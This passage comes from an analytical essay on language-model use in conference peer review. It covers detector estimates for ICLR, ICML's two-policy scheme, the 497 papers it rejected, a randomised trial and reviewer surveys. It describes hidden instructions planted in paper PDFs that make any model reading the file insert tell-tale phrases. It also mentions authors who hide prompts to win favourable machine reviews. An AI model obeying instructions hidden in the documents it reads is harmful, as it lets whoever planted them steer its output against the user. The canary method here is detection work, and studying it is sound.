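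| ICLR 2024 | 15.8% | Reviews in which a model probably had some part | GPTZero, less its false positives |
| ICLR 2026 | 21% | Reviews classified as fully machine-written | EditLens, top category only |

The 2026 figure closest to the 15.8% is the "over half" of reviews in which Pangram found any model involvement. The 2024 figure closest to the 21% is the about 7% of reviews that GPTZero considered almost certainly not human, although that reflects confidence that a model was involved, not an estimate of how much it wrote. Both comparisons suggest that model use roughly tripled in two years, but this is uncertain because the company, the detector and the models that reviewers used all changed in between.

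Using the same detector for every year removes some of these problems. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) did this for ICLR and found almost no generated reviews in 2022 and 2023, then growth in 2024 and a sharper rise in 2025. *CoCoNUTS* (2025) used a detector that focuses on a review's content and also found that the share of purely machine-written reviews rose each year. Most of the model use it detected, however, looked like language polishing.

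But the trend still depends on the detector. Gusev ran two detectors on ICLR reviews up to the 2027 conference, whose reviews became public in November 2026. He set each detector's threshold to flag only one in a thousand reviews written before 2023.

| Share of ICLR reviews flagged | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELD | 6.1% | 17.8% | 44.6% | 62.7% |
| GigaCheck | 5.8% | 15.9% | 16.5% | 16.8% |

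The detectors nearly agree for two years, but then the flagged share either more than triples or stays flat, depending on the detector. Gusev's tests on reviews of known origin provide a possible explanation. MELD caught all 5,000 reviews that models had generated from papers, but it also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that a model had only polished. GigaCheck flagged 7.7% of the polished reviews but missed about a third of the generated ones.

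MELD's rise therefore probably includes a good deal of polishing, and GigaCheck's plateau may partly reflect a failure to detect text from newer models. Pangram's 21% for 2026 lies between the two. All the series show a steep rise in model use between the 2024 and 2025 conferences, but they don't show how much fully generated reviewing has grown since.

### What ICLR's rules required

ICLR's policy, set out before reviewing began, required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and take responsibility for everything in their reviews, including a model's mistakes. If a reviewer broke these rules, ICLR could desk-reject the reviewer's own submissions, which means turning them down without completing their review.

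The policy did not plainly forbid a review written entirely by a model. ICLR called this an "extreme possibility" and said it could violate the conference's code of ethics if the review contained falsehoods or if the reviewer broke confidentiality by giving an unpublished paper to an outside service. Emi adds that the reviewer could also violate the code by passing off a model's opinion as their own.

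Researchers have since disagreed about what the policy allows. Saha and colleagues describe it as permitting only polishing and similar help, while Baumann and colleagues list ICLR 2026 among the conferences that let reviewers write with models. A reviewer who disclosed a generated review, checked every statement and used a confidential service would at least have had a defence. Pangram classified the reviews' text without separating disclosed from undisclosed use, so its 21% does not measure either violations or covert use.

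### The response and the sanctions

On 19 November, the day after Pangram's announcement, ICLR warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references would face consequences, including the rejection of their own papers. It asked authors who had received such reviews to send evidence confidentially to the area chairs. Detectors would help find suspicious reviews, but area chairs and senior area chairs would have to identify the problems in them. The conference expected this to take one or two weeks and promised to report on the papers it rejected and on irresponsible reviewers.

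Relying on authors to complain was a weak way to catch machine-written reviews because, as Plagiarism Today pointed out, such reviews tend to be more favourable, which gives authors little reason to report them. Complaints would come mostly from authors who had received harsh ones. In one such case, described in the blog post on ICLR's reviews, the authors withdrew a promising paper after two very negative reviews that Pangram had classified as entirely machine-written.

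Someone then exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews, and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for many of the papers. ICLR received reports of threats and attempts at collusion. It froze the discussion, restored all scores to their values before the authors' replies, and assigned a new area chair to every paper. The people judging the suspicious reviews now also had to work out how an interrupted discussion would have ended.

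In its later retrospective, ICLR says it asked area chairs to consider its detectors' alerts when reporting low-quality reviews. The chairs did not want to punish reviewers who had used a model for help with writing but had made reasonable judgments. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for low-quality work would lose their place in the reviewing pool.

ICLR gave no number for those removals. It also reported no case of rejecting a reviewer's own papers over a machine-written review, the penalty it had threatened in November. The model-related desk rejections it did describe were for papers with invented references. At least three people had checked each of those cases, and they could verify that a cited work did not exist.

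ICLR's approach protected reviewers from being punished solely because a detector flagged their reviews. But a reviewer who secretly submitted a competent machine-written review faced little risk of punishment, because area chairs were looking for poor reviews, not undisclosed use of language models. Removal from the reviewer pool may also do little to deter people who review only because the conference requires it.

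## Early 2026: ICML plants hidden instructions to catch banned use

ICLR acted against bad reviews but mostly not against undisclosed model use. ICML was stricter when it began reviewing a few months later. It gave every reviewer an explicit rule on using models and hid instructions in the submitted papers to help catch those who broke it. In March 2026 it rejected 497 submissions because an author of each had used a model to review other people's work after agreeing not to.

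### Two policies and how people chose

In 2025 ICML banned all model use by reviewers. When Agarwal and colleagues surveyed past reviewers that November, about 40% of respondents strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission to use models. About 40% also said that losing a model's writing help would hamper them and might lead them to stop reviewing. The organisers wrote two rules because any single rule would have alienated many people.

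| May a reviewer... | Conservative (Policy A) | Permissive (Policy B) |
|---|---|---|
| use a search engine or spelling checker that happens to contain a model? | Yes | Yes |
| ask a model to explain the paper or its background? | No | Yes |
| ask a model to find related work? | No | Yes |
| have a model polish a finished review? | No | Yes |
| ask a model for a summary of the paper? | No | No |
| ask a model for strengths, weaknesses or questions for the authors? | No | No |
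| have a model outline or write the review? | No | No |

Reviewers under the permissive policy could upload papers only to services that don't train on the data and that limit how long they keep it. ICML suggested that reviewers read the paper with a model available for questions, write the strengths, weaknesses and overall judgment without it, and then use it only to polish the text. The organisers conceded that they could not realistically enforce parts of this policy, such as the choice of service.

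Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper or accept either. If they required it, any of them who also reviewed for ICML had to be willing to review without models. Kim and colleagues report that authors required the conservative policy for 7,041 main-track papers (29.4%). In the November survey, about half of respondents had said they would require it, but only 74 people answered.

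ICML also asked 16,824 reviewers which policy they preferred. Of these, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% were fine with either. ICML's published rules had warned that some people who preferred the permissive policy might be assigned the conservative one if the conference ran short of reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the end, all the reviewers assigned the conservative policy had either chosen it or said they would accept either.

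The ban still covered 63% of reviewers, because ICML assigned it to about nine in ten of those who were fine with either policy. It also applied to 486 people whom area chairs recruited during the reviewing period and who had no choice of policy. Each reviewer had one policy for all their papers, and every paper assigned to them carried a reminder of it. Reviewers who had a choice and broke the ban could not complain that ICML had imposed it over their objections. But "fine with either" is a weaker commitment than choosing the ban, and some people may have ticked it without thinking much about what it would take to write five reviews without a model.

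### Two phrases from a dictionary of 170,000

ICML took its detection method from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who co-wrote the paper, was also ICML's scientific integrity chair.

The organisers compiled a dictionary of about 170,000 phrases. For each paper, they picked two at random and hid an instruction in the PDF for any model reading the file to include both in the review. Software then searched each review for its paper's two phrases, and a person checked every match for an innocent explanation, such as a reviewer who had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

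If both phrases appear in a review and the reviewer isn't reporting them, a model almost certainly read the conference's copy of the paper and some of its output ended up in the review. A grammar checker that saw only the reviewer's draft could not have added the phrases. The method therefore avoids the main weakness of text detectors, which can mistake polished human writing for machine writing. But the phrases don't show how much the model contributed. Agarwal and colleagues stressed that they were not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

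The random draw makes the evidence strong because the chance of a false match doesn't depend on assumptions about how people write. An organiser could instead search for words that models overuse, but Rao and colleagues point out that a reviewer who naturally uses those words would then come under suspicion in every review.

### Why a chance match is so unlikely

Suppose that a person writes a review unaided, and that it happens to contain *m* phrases from a dictionary of *W*. If the organisers draw one phrase at random for that paper, the chance that they drew one of those *m* is *m*/*W*. The chance of at least one false match across all the reviews can't be greater than the sum of the individual chances:

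family-wise error rate ≤ (m₁ + m₂ + ... + mₙ) / W

The family-wise error rate is the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole collection.

Rao and colleagues tested several kinds of phrase. The best was an invented citation that combined one of 9,999 common surnames with one of 11 years, for 109,989 possibilities. In the journal version, *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, they checked 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, none of them of papers with hidden instructions. Reviewers cite real papers, so these reviews contained about 700 of the possible citations by coincidence. The risk of even one false flag was therefore at most about 700 / 109,989, or 0.6%. The test raised no false flags on these reviews or on 10,022 from ICLR 2021, and it found all 100 machine-written reviews the researchers had mixed in.

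A poor dictionary gives much worse results. Rao and colleagues also tried 1,000 rare technical terms, but the average ICLR 2024 review contained nearly five of them. If they had drawn one term per paper and flagged every match, they would have wrongly flagged about 130 reviews.

The usual way to control this risk, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. To keep the overall risk at 5% across 28,028 reviews, the false-flag risk for each review could be only about 1 in 560,000. A single citation drawn from 109,989 can't make the risk that low, so the organisers could never flag anyone. The method of Rao and colleagues avoids this problem by counting the phrases that the reviews actually contain. Most reviews contain none of the citations and so add nothing to the total risk.

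ICML reduced the risk further by requiring two phrases. The number of possible pairs is

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

After the penalties, Agarwal and colleagues calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews written under the ban. By comparison, a detector that wrongly flagged one human review in a thousand would produce about 53 false accusations across that many human-written reviews.

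It may seem odd that the risk isn't smaller still. Dividing 53,000 reviews by 14.4 billion pairs gives about 1 in 270,000. But a human review can contain several dictionary phrases by coincidence, and each two of them form a pair that the organisers might have drawn. ICML has not said how common this was, but an average of about eight phrases per review would produce its figure:

53,000 × (8 × 7 / 2) / 14.4 billion ≈ 0.0001

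The second phrase mattered because the same reviews would have produced two or three false flags with only one phrase per paper (53,000 × 8 / 170,000 ≈ 2.5).

The 1 in 10,000 figure covers only coincidence, not the risk of a software fault or of a human checker misreading a case where the reviewer innocently quoted the phrases.

### 795 reviews and 497 papers

| Group | Number | What ICML did |
|---|---|---|
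| Reviews under the ban that were flagged | 795 | Deleted them |
| Reviewers who wrote them | 506 | See the rows below |
| Those who were reciprocal reviewers for a paper under review | 398 | Rejected 497 of their papers |
| Those who were not | 108 | Had no such paper to reject |
| Reviewers flagged on more than half of their reviews | 51 | Deleted all their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool |

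The rejected papers made up about 2% of all submissions. ICML first attributed them to 506 reciprocal reviewers, then corrected the number to 398 on 26 March.

Only about one in ten of the flagged reviewers was flagged on more than half of their reviews. ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline had found that most leading models followed the hidden instruction over 80% of the time. At that rate, a reviewer who pasted in a model's text for all five of their papers would have had about a 94% chance of being flagged on at least three. This suggests that most of the people caught had pasted in a model's text for only some of their papers, perhaps when they ran out of time. This inference is shaky, because whether a model follows the instruction may depend on how it reads a PDF. A chatbot that read files in a way that often missed the instruction would probably miss it in several of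 a reviewer's papers, even if the reviewer had used it for all of them.

ICML ran the same check on reviews under the permissive policy. It flagged nearly 1,000 of roughly 34,000 reviews (2.9%), compared with 1.5% of those under the ban. The organisers took no action against these reviewers, who were allowed to give the paper to a model and have it polish their text. Some of them may have let the model write the whole review, which their policy forbade, but the phrases alone couldn't prove it. People who chose the permissive policy were probably keener on models to begin with, so the gap doesn't mean that the ban halved model use.

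The 1.5% figure is a lower bound. Correcting for models that ignored the instruction a fifth of the time would raise it only to about 1.9%, and would still miss reviewers who took a model's opinion but not its wording. The method was also public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless and egregious cases. In an anonymous survey in July, after the review process had ended, more than a fifth of respondents who had reviewed under the ban admitted using a model.

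### NeurIPS adopts the method

By early summer NeurIPS had also hidden instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, using a method Shah had shared with its organisers. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the response was more hostile than Shah had found at ICML.

NeurIPS based its rules on confidentiality. Under its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026), reviewers could use only a model that the conference provided, and only on papers where it gave permission. That model was part of an experiment in which the organisers logged everything that participating reviewers typed. In the datasets track, reviewers could not use models at all. The Transmitter reports that reviewers could still use chatbots for background research, but the handbook's wording is stricter.

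Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that the hidden instructions presume bad faith and so damage the relationship that reviewing depends on. He also said that when he found an instruction in the first of his eight assigned papers, he assumed the authors had planted it to manipulate the review, so he initially flagged and rejected the paper. He withdrew the flag after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading a discussion of it on Reddit.

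The mistake was reasonable, because authors have hidden instructions in papers to get favourable machine reviews, and conferences treat this as serious misconduct. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to reject every submission by an author involved in it, even if some co-authors knew nothing. When a conference hides its own instructions, a reviewer who notices them may therefore penalise an honest author. NeurIPS said it was telling anyone who reported a hidden instruction not to penalise the paper. That doesn't help when a reviewer lowers a score without reporting the instruction, and nobody knows how often this happened.

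Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own submission. She called the approach a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address peer review's larger problems and puts too much blame on reviewers, who are only the most visible point of failure. Hidden instructions don't reduce workload, which is one of those problems. But overload explains a late or thin review better than it explains a false assurance that no model was involved. An overloaded ICML reviewer could also have asked for the permissive policy.

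According to Atito, the telltale phrases at NeurIPS included "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. That would not matter if the organisers drew phrases at random for each paper and required an unlikely combination. If they used the same phrases throughout, ICML's figure of 1 in 10,000 would not apply, and the risk of a false accusation would depend on how often reviewers use those words. NeurIPS said that discussing details would make the check less effective and declined to do so, which means its reviewers can't tell how strong the evidence against them would be.

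Shah defends the method as "viable and feasible" and told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for it at ICML. He attributes this to frustration with colleagues who paste in machine-written reviews without any effort. His account may be biased, because he helped invent the check and led its use, and because people who write to the organisers are not a random sample. It is still plausible, since reviewers also have their own papers reviewed. Several respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues also praised ICML's check, although they called it "already obsolete" because reviewers and newer models could avoid it.

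Whether hidden instructions erode trust depends partly on whose trust is meant. For nearly 30% of ICML's papers, authors had asked for reviews done without language models, and the conference had promised them that. Without some check, ICML would have relied entirely on reviewers' honesty to keep its promise. It had announced in December that it would use automated tools to look for model use, though it did not describe this one, so its reviewers had less reason to feel ambushed than Auer, who had to work out from a second paper and a Reddit thread who had planted the text.

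### Is rejecting a reviewer's own paper fair?

The case for rejecting an offending reviewer's own papers is strongest when this hurts no one else. The reviewers had accepted their assigned rule, and ICML's policy had warned them that breaking it could get their submissions rejected. The evidence against them was also much stronger than a detector score. Unpaid reviewers may not mind being removed from the reviewer pool, so they have little to lose except their own papers.

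Most papers have several authors, though, and the co-authors lose just as much. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, urge the heads of research groups to be vigilant, and warn that they could lose all their papers over peer-review abuse they knew nothing about. Vigilance makes sense for the contents of a joint paper, but it is strange to ask co-authors to watch for offences in each other's reviews. ICML requires reviewers to keep the papers they review confidential, so a co-author who asked to see a colleague's reviews would be inviting another violation.

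One reply is that each paper's authors nominate its reciprocal reviewer, so they vouch for that person and share the consequences. That justifies some collective penalty if the nominee never turns in a review, since the authors then received reviews without providing any in return. It is less convincing for misconduct that nobody else on the team could have noticed. At ICML's overall acceptance rate of 26.6%, about 130 of the 497 papers would have been accepted. Their authors could submit them elsewhere, but a delay of several months can matter a great deal to a student who needs a publication before applying for jobs.

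The penalty was also uneven. A reciprocal reviewer lost a paper over a single flagged review, whether the model had polished a few sentences or written everything. The 108 flagged reviewers who were not reciprocal reviewers for a paper under review broke the same rule but lost no submission for it. The check mostly catches careless reviewers, so someone who delegated every judgment but hid it well would have kept their paper. Agarwal and colleagues describe no appeal process, but they say that some penalised reviewers wrote to admit the violation and accept responsibility.

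The penalties also hurt other authors. Deleting the 795 reviews left some area chairs looking for replacements mid-process, and the organisers warned that reviewers whose own papers had been rejected might stop responding. The papers assigned to those reviewers could then get less attention than if ICML had waited to impose penalties until after the decisions. But waiting would have meant that area chairs made those decisions with reviews that broke the authors' conditions still in place.

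A fairer penalty would fall on the reviewer who broke the rule. Some survey respondents suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting for several years. A submission ban would still affect collaborators, but they would know about it before starting a joint paper. ICML can already give the names of people who broke its ethics rules to other conferences that ask for them, so a ban could extend beyond one venue. The 2026 rejections were defensible as a penalty for the 398 reviewers, who had agreed to the rule and had fair warning, but much harder to justify for co-authors who could not have prevented the offence.

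## 2026: a randomised test of a ban, and what reviewers admitted

About half of ICML's reviewers had said that either of its two rules suited them, so the organisers could randomly assign some of them to one. Kim and colleagues ran this experiment with the organisers from January to April 2026 and surveyed reviewers anonymously in July. Putting a paper under the ban made almost no difference to its scores or its chance of acceptance. But many reviewers used a model even when their rule forbade it, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of using models than it first appears.

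Reviewers could have known about the experiment, because ICML's *LLM Policy* announced the random assignment. It also said that the program chairs would compensate for any systematic differences they found between the two rules. Such a correction could have hidden an effect on decisions, but the reviewers' scores hardly differed either.

### Switching papers and switching reviewers

The researchers randomised papers and reviewers separately. Authors had agreed to let reviewers use models on 16,877 main-track papers. The researchers moved a random tenth of these (1,686) to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy.

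This comparison is large, but it does not isolate the effect of the ban. Reviewers working under the ban could also review papers under the permissive policy, and by ICML's totals they wrote roughly four in ten of those reviews. Putting a paper under the ban also changed who could review it, because anyone who had insisted on the permissive policy was no longer eligible.

For the second comparison, the researchers took 1,920 reviewers who were willing to accept either policy and whose assigned papers all allowed models. After ICML had matched papers to reviewers, they randomly assigned 1,008 of these reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Reviewers from both groups reviewed 940 of the same papers. Comparing their reviews of each paper removes differences between papers, and the random assignment balances the two groups of reviewers. However, the sample is narrower because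 it excludes everyone with a firm preference for or against models.

Positive numbers in the table mean a higher value under the permissive policy, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Kim and colleagues report significance tests but no confidence intervals for the first three results in the middle column, so those intervals are rough calculations from their published figures.

| Outcome | Comparing papers | Comparing reviewers |
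|---|---|---|
| Share of papers accepted | −0.5 points (−2.7 to 1.7) | not measured |
| Score (1 to 6) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.05) | 0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | −0.02 (−0.04 to 0.01) | 0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 250 (204 to 296) | 199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's quality rating (standardised) | 0.08 (0.05 to 0.12) | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy. Authors therefore had little reason to worry that insisting on the ban would hurt their chances of acceptance, although an effect of two percentage points in either direction is still possible.

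Because ban reviewers also worked on permissive papers, Kim and colleagues checked whether this mixing had hidden an effect. They grouped the 12,297 permissive papers with exactly four reviewers by how many of the four were allowed to use models, from none to all. Outcomes were similar across the groups. Nobody had randomised that number, so this is only a rough check.

The clearest difference is in length. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer, which is about 30 to 40 words.

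### Were the longer reviews better?

Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive papers slightly higher in quality, by 0.08 standard deviations. The researchers had standardised each chair's ratings to allow for harsh and lenient chairs. Part of the difference may be because chairs favoured longer reviews.

An earlier experiment gives reason to suspect this. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, padded ten reviews from NeurIPS 2022 without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote the answers to the multiple-choice questions into the text, which lengthened the average review from 268 words to 755. They showed either the original or the padded version to 458 people who had reviewed or chaired other papers at the conference. The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point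 scale, and 0.39 points higher among the area chairs alone. The evaluators also thought the padded reviews covered the required aspects better and showed more understanding of the paper.

The difference in length was far smaller at ICML, but so was the difference in ratings. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap in quality fell from 0.08 to 0.04. This doesn't prove that the extra words were padding, because a longer review may contain more useful material.

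ICML's rating form, by contrast, may have lowered the ratings of reviews that looked machine-written. The lowest grade, 0, was for generic or dismissive reviews and for any review that "appears to be fully LLM-generated". An area chair who recognised machine prose therefore had grounds to mark the review down even if its criticisms were correct.

The comparison of reviewers found no difference in quality, though its interval is wide enough to include 0.08. The two results could also differ because some reviewers of the permissive papers had insisted on that policy, and they may write better-rated reviews for reasons unrelated to models. Neither comparison measured whether the reviews were accurate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written reviews may look better to an area chair while containing no more correct or useful information, or even less.

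### The effect of the rule and the effect of the model

The researchers ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each randomised group of reviewers. It rated 48.2% of the reviews human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The difference of 12.8 percentage points (roughly 7 to 19, allowing for chance) shows that the ban changed what some reviewers did.

But the ban changed Pangram's verdict on only about one review in eight. About half of the reviews had detectable machine text even when the rule forbade it, and about a third had none even when the rule allowed some use. If using a model changes a reviewer's score, a comparison of the two policies will show only a fraction of that change:

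effect of the rule = effect of using a model × difference in use

Rearranging this gives an estimate for the use itself:

effect of using a model = 0.002 / 0.128 ≈ 0.02 points

Dividing the ends of the confidence interval by the same number gives a range of about −0.5 to +0.55 points on the six-point scale. Kim and colleagues do not make this calculation and say only that their results describe the effect of assigning a policy, not of any particular kind of use.

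At the ends of this wide range, a model would have made half the reviewers who used one a full step harsher or a full step more generous, for example by turning a "weak reject" into a "weak accept". Allowing for the uncertainty in the 12.8 points as well would widen the range to about ±0.6.

Economists and medical researchers often make this kind of correction when people in a trial do not follow their assignment. It depends on several assumptions:

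- The rule changed scores only by changing whether people used a model. This fails if a ban also makes reviewers read more carefully or puts them in a worse mood.
- Nobody used a model because the rule forbade it. This seems safe.
- Each reviewer's score was unaffected by the rule that other reviewers followed. This is doubtful for final scores, since reviewers of the same paper discuss it.
- Pangram's categories are a fair measure of use.

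The last assumption matters most. In tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram classified 74.7% of model-polished reviews as human-written, and no text detector can tell when a reviewer only asked a model to explain the paper. If the ban also stopped much of the use that Pangram can't detect, the real difference in use was larger than 12.8 points and the range should be narrower.

The survey gives an idea of how much narrower the range would be. Of the reviewers who responded, 662 said they had used a model, 165 of them under the ban. Even if everyone who was unsure of their policy or left that question blank had used one, at least 343 of the 425 reviewers under the permissive policy must have used one too, or 81%. Under the ban, 22.5% admitted using one. With that gap of 58 points, the range shrinks to about ±0.12, which is probably too narrow because many respondents had chosen their own policy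 and those under the ban had a reason to hide their use.

The comparison of papers provides another check. Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews for switched papers as human-written, against 37.0% for papers left under the permissive policy. Dividing the score difference by this 21.8-point gap gives a range of about −0.1 to +0.25. The first assumption is less secure here because switching a paper also changed who reviewed it.

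ICML's penalties could also have affected the scores. If the comparison leaves out the reviews that Agarwal and colleagues deleted, the ban group lost some of its most blatant machine-written reviews while the permissive group kept all of its own. But the deleted reviews were 1.5% of those under the ban, so even if their scores had averaged a full point higher than the rest, deleting them would have lowered the group's average by only about 0.015.

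### Why this does not refute the earlier finding of higher scores

Russo Latona and colleagues found that assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 scored papers 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper. ICLR's scale ran from 1 to 10 and ICML's from 1 to 6, so a proportionate effect at ICML would be about 0.08 points. All the ranges above include both 0.08 and zero.

An effect of that size would have been almost impossible to detect by comparing reviewers. If using a model adds 0.08 points and the ban changes use in one review in eight, average scores under the two policies would differ by only 0.01 points. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would have needed nearly a hundred times the 940 shared papers they had, or several times the number in the whole conference.

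The calculation also covers only reviewers whose behaviour the rule changed. Reviewers who would use a model under either policy do not affect the estimate, because they are equally common in both groups. They include the covert users and probably many of the reviewers who rely on models most, so the experiment could have missed a large effect among them. The reviewers who gave up models because of the ban were willing to follow a rule. When allowed to use models, such reviewers may mostly polish their text or ask about background, which gives a model little chance to influence the score.

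The models had also changed between the conferences, so GPT-4's leniency at ICLR 2024 may be a poor guide to how lenient the models used by ICML's reviewers were in 2026.

None of this confirms that models caused the higher scores at ICLR, since the experiment is equally compatible with no effect. But a conference that enforces a ban about as well as ICML did will probably not shift its average scores by more than a few hundredths of a point.

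NeurIPS is trying a design that comes closer to testing model use itself. According to NeurIPS's *ai reviewing experiment*, volunteers review either without a model, with one they can use freely, or with one that comes with structured guidance. The area chairs who assess the reviews do not know which condition produced them. Conversations with the models are logged, which should make it clearer who used a model and how, but reviewers who agree to have every prompt recorded are unlikely to be the ones who secretly hand their reviews to a model.

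### What reviewers admitted

In the July survey, 662 of 1,311 reviewers (50.5%) said they had used a model at some point in the review process. Among those under the ban, 165 of 732 (22.5%) reported using one. Among those under the permissive policy, 155 of 425 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy still prohibited.

Reviewers with top awards were overrepresented in the survey, but reweighting the answers to correct for this changed the results only slightly, to 23.3% and 35.9%. Reweighting can't correct for dishonest answers or for guilty reviewers who ignored the invitation.

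The two figures describe different kinds of rule-breaking. Under the ban, using ChatGPT to correct one paragraph's grammar was a violation, whereas reviewers under the permissive policy had to go further to break their rule, usually by asking for help with the assessment. The 36.5% is therefore the closer measure of delegated judgment, even though it comes from the group with the looser rule.

Permissive reviewers reported these uses beyond what their policy allowed:

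| Use | Share of permissive reviewers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | 40.7% | Not addressed |
| Brainstorming feedback, questions or edge cases | 24.2% | Forbidden |
| Expanding notes into full text | 22.8% | Not addressed |
| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | 16.2% | Forbidden |
| Understanding, judging or answering the rebuttal | 15.3% | Not addressed |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | 14.8% | Forbidden |
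| Combining the views of several reviewers | 4.5% | Not addressed |

The most common uses among reviewers who used models were milder. About 74% had a model polish their writing, 67% used one to understand the paper and 38% used one to look at related work.

Some of the rule-breaking looks like honest confusion. The most common use in the table was checking whether a paper's mathematics and experiments were correct. This is a large part of what a conference wants from an expert, but the rule did not mention it. The permissive policy allows a reviewer to ask a model to explain a proof, but if the explanation reveals a gap, the reviewer has learned of a weakness from the model without asking for one.

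Kim and colleagues also asked reviewers whether any of their use of language models might have been inappropriate, and 527 answered in their own words. Those who admitted to doubtful use often blamed their workload or unclear limits. Some described "the sense of being overwhelmed by review load" and said they had relied on a model more than they intended. These explanations are plausible, but people who have broken a rule have reason to blame their circumstances.

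Others worried that the model had influenced their opinion. One reviewer did not feel that the review was completely their own, and another worried that they might have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Of the reviewers who used models, 11.1% said it had reduced their sense of ownership, 20.3% said it had increased it and 68.6% noticed no change. A sense of ownership is weak evidence of independent judgment, because a reviewer who agrees with a model's criticism may soon regard it as their own.

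About 84% of users said they had read and verified the model's output very or extremely carefully, and 83% said they would stand behind every substantive claim in their reviews, leaving about one in six who would not. The survey could not test whether users had checked the output as carefully as they said. While 76% said the model had saved them time, careful checking takes time, particularly when the output is a technical criticism rather than a corrected sentence.

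About 76% of users also said that models had improved their reviews, and 57% said that models had made them more confident in their evaluations. In the experiment, reviewers who were allowed to use models were no more confident than those under the ban, and area chairs rated their reviews no higher. Those comparisons can't rule out a benefit for individual users, for the same reason they can't rule out an effect on scores. But Kim and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, described by Shah, in which reviewers' confidence did not correlate with the quality of their reviews, measured by objective criteria such as whether the reviews contained false claims.

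Of the 609 reviewers who gave reasons for not using models, 61.7% mentioned complying with the policy, which helps explain why the ban had some effect. About a fifth distrusted the models' ability to review, and a similar share wanted to keep their judgment and responsibility to themselves. Only 12.2% said they did not need a model. The rule apparently mattered to many reviewers even though they were unlikely to be caught breaking it.

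### Area chairs used models about as often

Of the 160 area chairs who answered the ICML survey, 75 (46.9%) had used a model in that role. Sharma and colleagues found signs of model help in a similar share of ICLR 2025 meta-reviews (49%), although that figure counts texts rather than people. The ICML sample is small, and fewer than one in ten area chairs responded.

They used models differently from reviewers. Of the 72 who described their use, 47% had used a model to polish their writing and 46% to combine the reviewers' opinions. Only 17% had used one to understand a paper, 8% to identify its strengths and weaknesses, and 6% to draft part of a meta-review.

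Combining the reviews is the core of an area chair's work. Four reviewers may disagree because one misread the paper, or because one noticed a flaw that the others missed. The area chair has to decide which, and a summary that treats the objection as one concern among several can hide the flaw. An area chair's mistake is also harder to correct than a reviewer's, because each paper has several reviewers and usually one area chair.

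ICML's lack of guidance for area chairs also affected those who did not use a model. About 30% of those who explained why mentioned policy, and some of them did not know whether they were allowed to use one.

Area chairs who used models reported benefits similar to those reviewers reported. About 73% said they saved time, and 69% thought their meta-reviews had improved. Most noticed no change in how deeply they interacted with reviewers, while 18% reported more interaction and 8% reported less.

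### Three counts of the same forbidden use

ICML's ban is unusual in that researchers have measured compliance with it in three ways. The results range from 1.5% to more than half.

| Measure | Result under the ban | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews | Reviews containing text from a model that read the conference's PDF and obeyed the hidden instruction |
| Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers | People who admit to any use of a model, on any of their reviews |
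| Pangram | 51.8% of reviews | Reviews that the detector rated as machine-written or mixed |

Part of the gap between the first two figures arises because one counts reviews and the other counts reviewers. The survey also left out the 506 reviewers caught by the phrases, about 4.5% of those under the ban. Including them raises the share of reviewers who admitted using a model or were caught doing so from 22.5% to about 26%.

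The rest of the gap is unsurprising because the hidden phrases mainly exposed people who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the form.

The gap between the survey results and Pangram's results is harder to explain. Each reviewer wrote about the same number of reviews, so if half of the reviews contained machine-generated text, at least about half of the reviewers must have used a model. Either many of them did not admit it or Pangram was wrong about many reviews.

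Pangram's known error rates on unaided human writing are much too low to account for this. But they come from reviews written before ChatGPT, and reviewers may since have picked up phrases from reading machine prose. Some may also have used a translation service or a writing assistant without thinking of it as a language model. ICML allowed spelling checkers that contained one, so a few of the reviews Pangram flagged may not have broken the rule.

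Underreporting probably explains more of the gap. In the trial with Prolific workers, telling people not to use AI reduced their admissions far more than it reduced their use. ICML reviewers who admitted to using a model were also admitting to a false statement on the review form. The survey was anonymous, but it came from the conference that had rejected 497 papers over the same offence four months earlier. The reviewers who spent nine minutes on an unpaid survey were also probably more conscientious than average.

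The safest conclusion is that at least a quarter of the reviewers under the ban, and quite possibly more than half, used a model. On those figures, the hidden phrases caught between one in six and one in eleven of those who broke the rule. None of the three measures shows how often a model made the judgment. Pangram's 51.8% includes both fully generated reviews and mixed ones, in which a person may have supplied every opinion.

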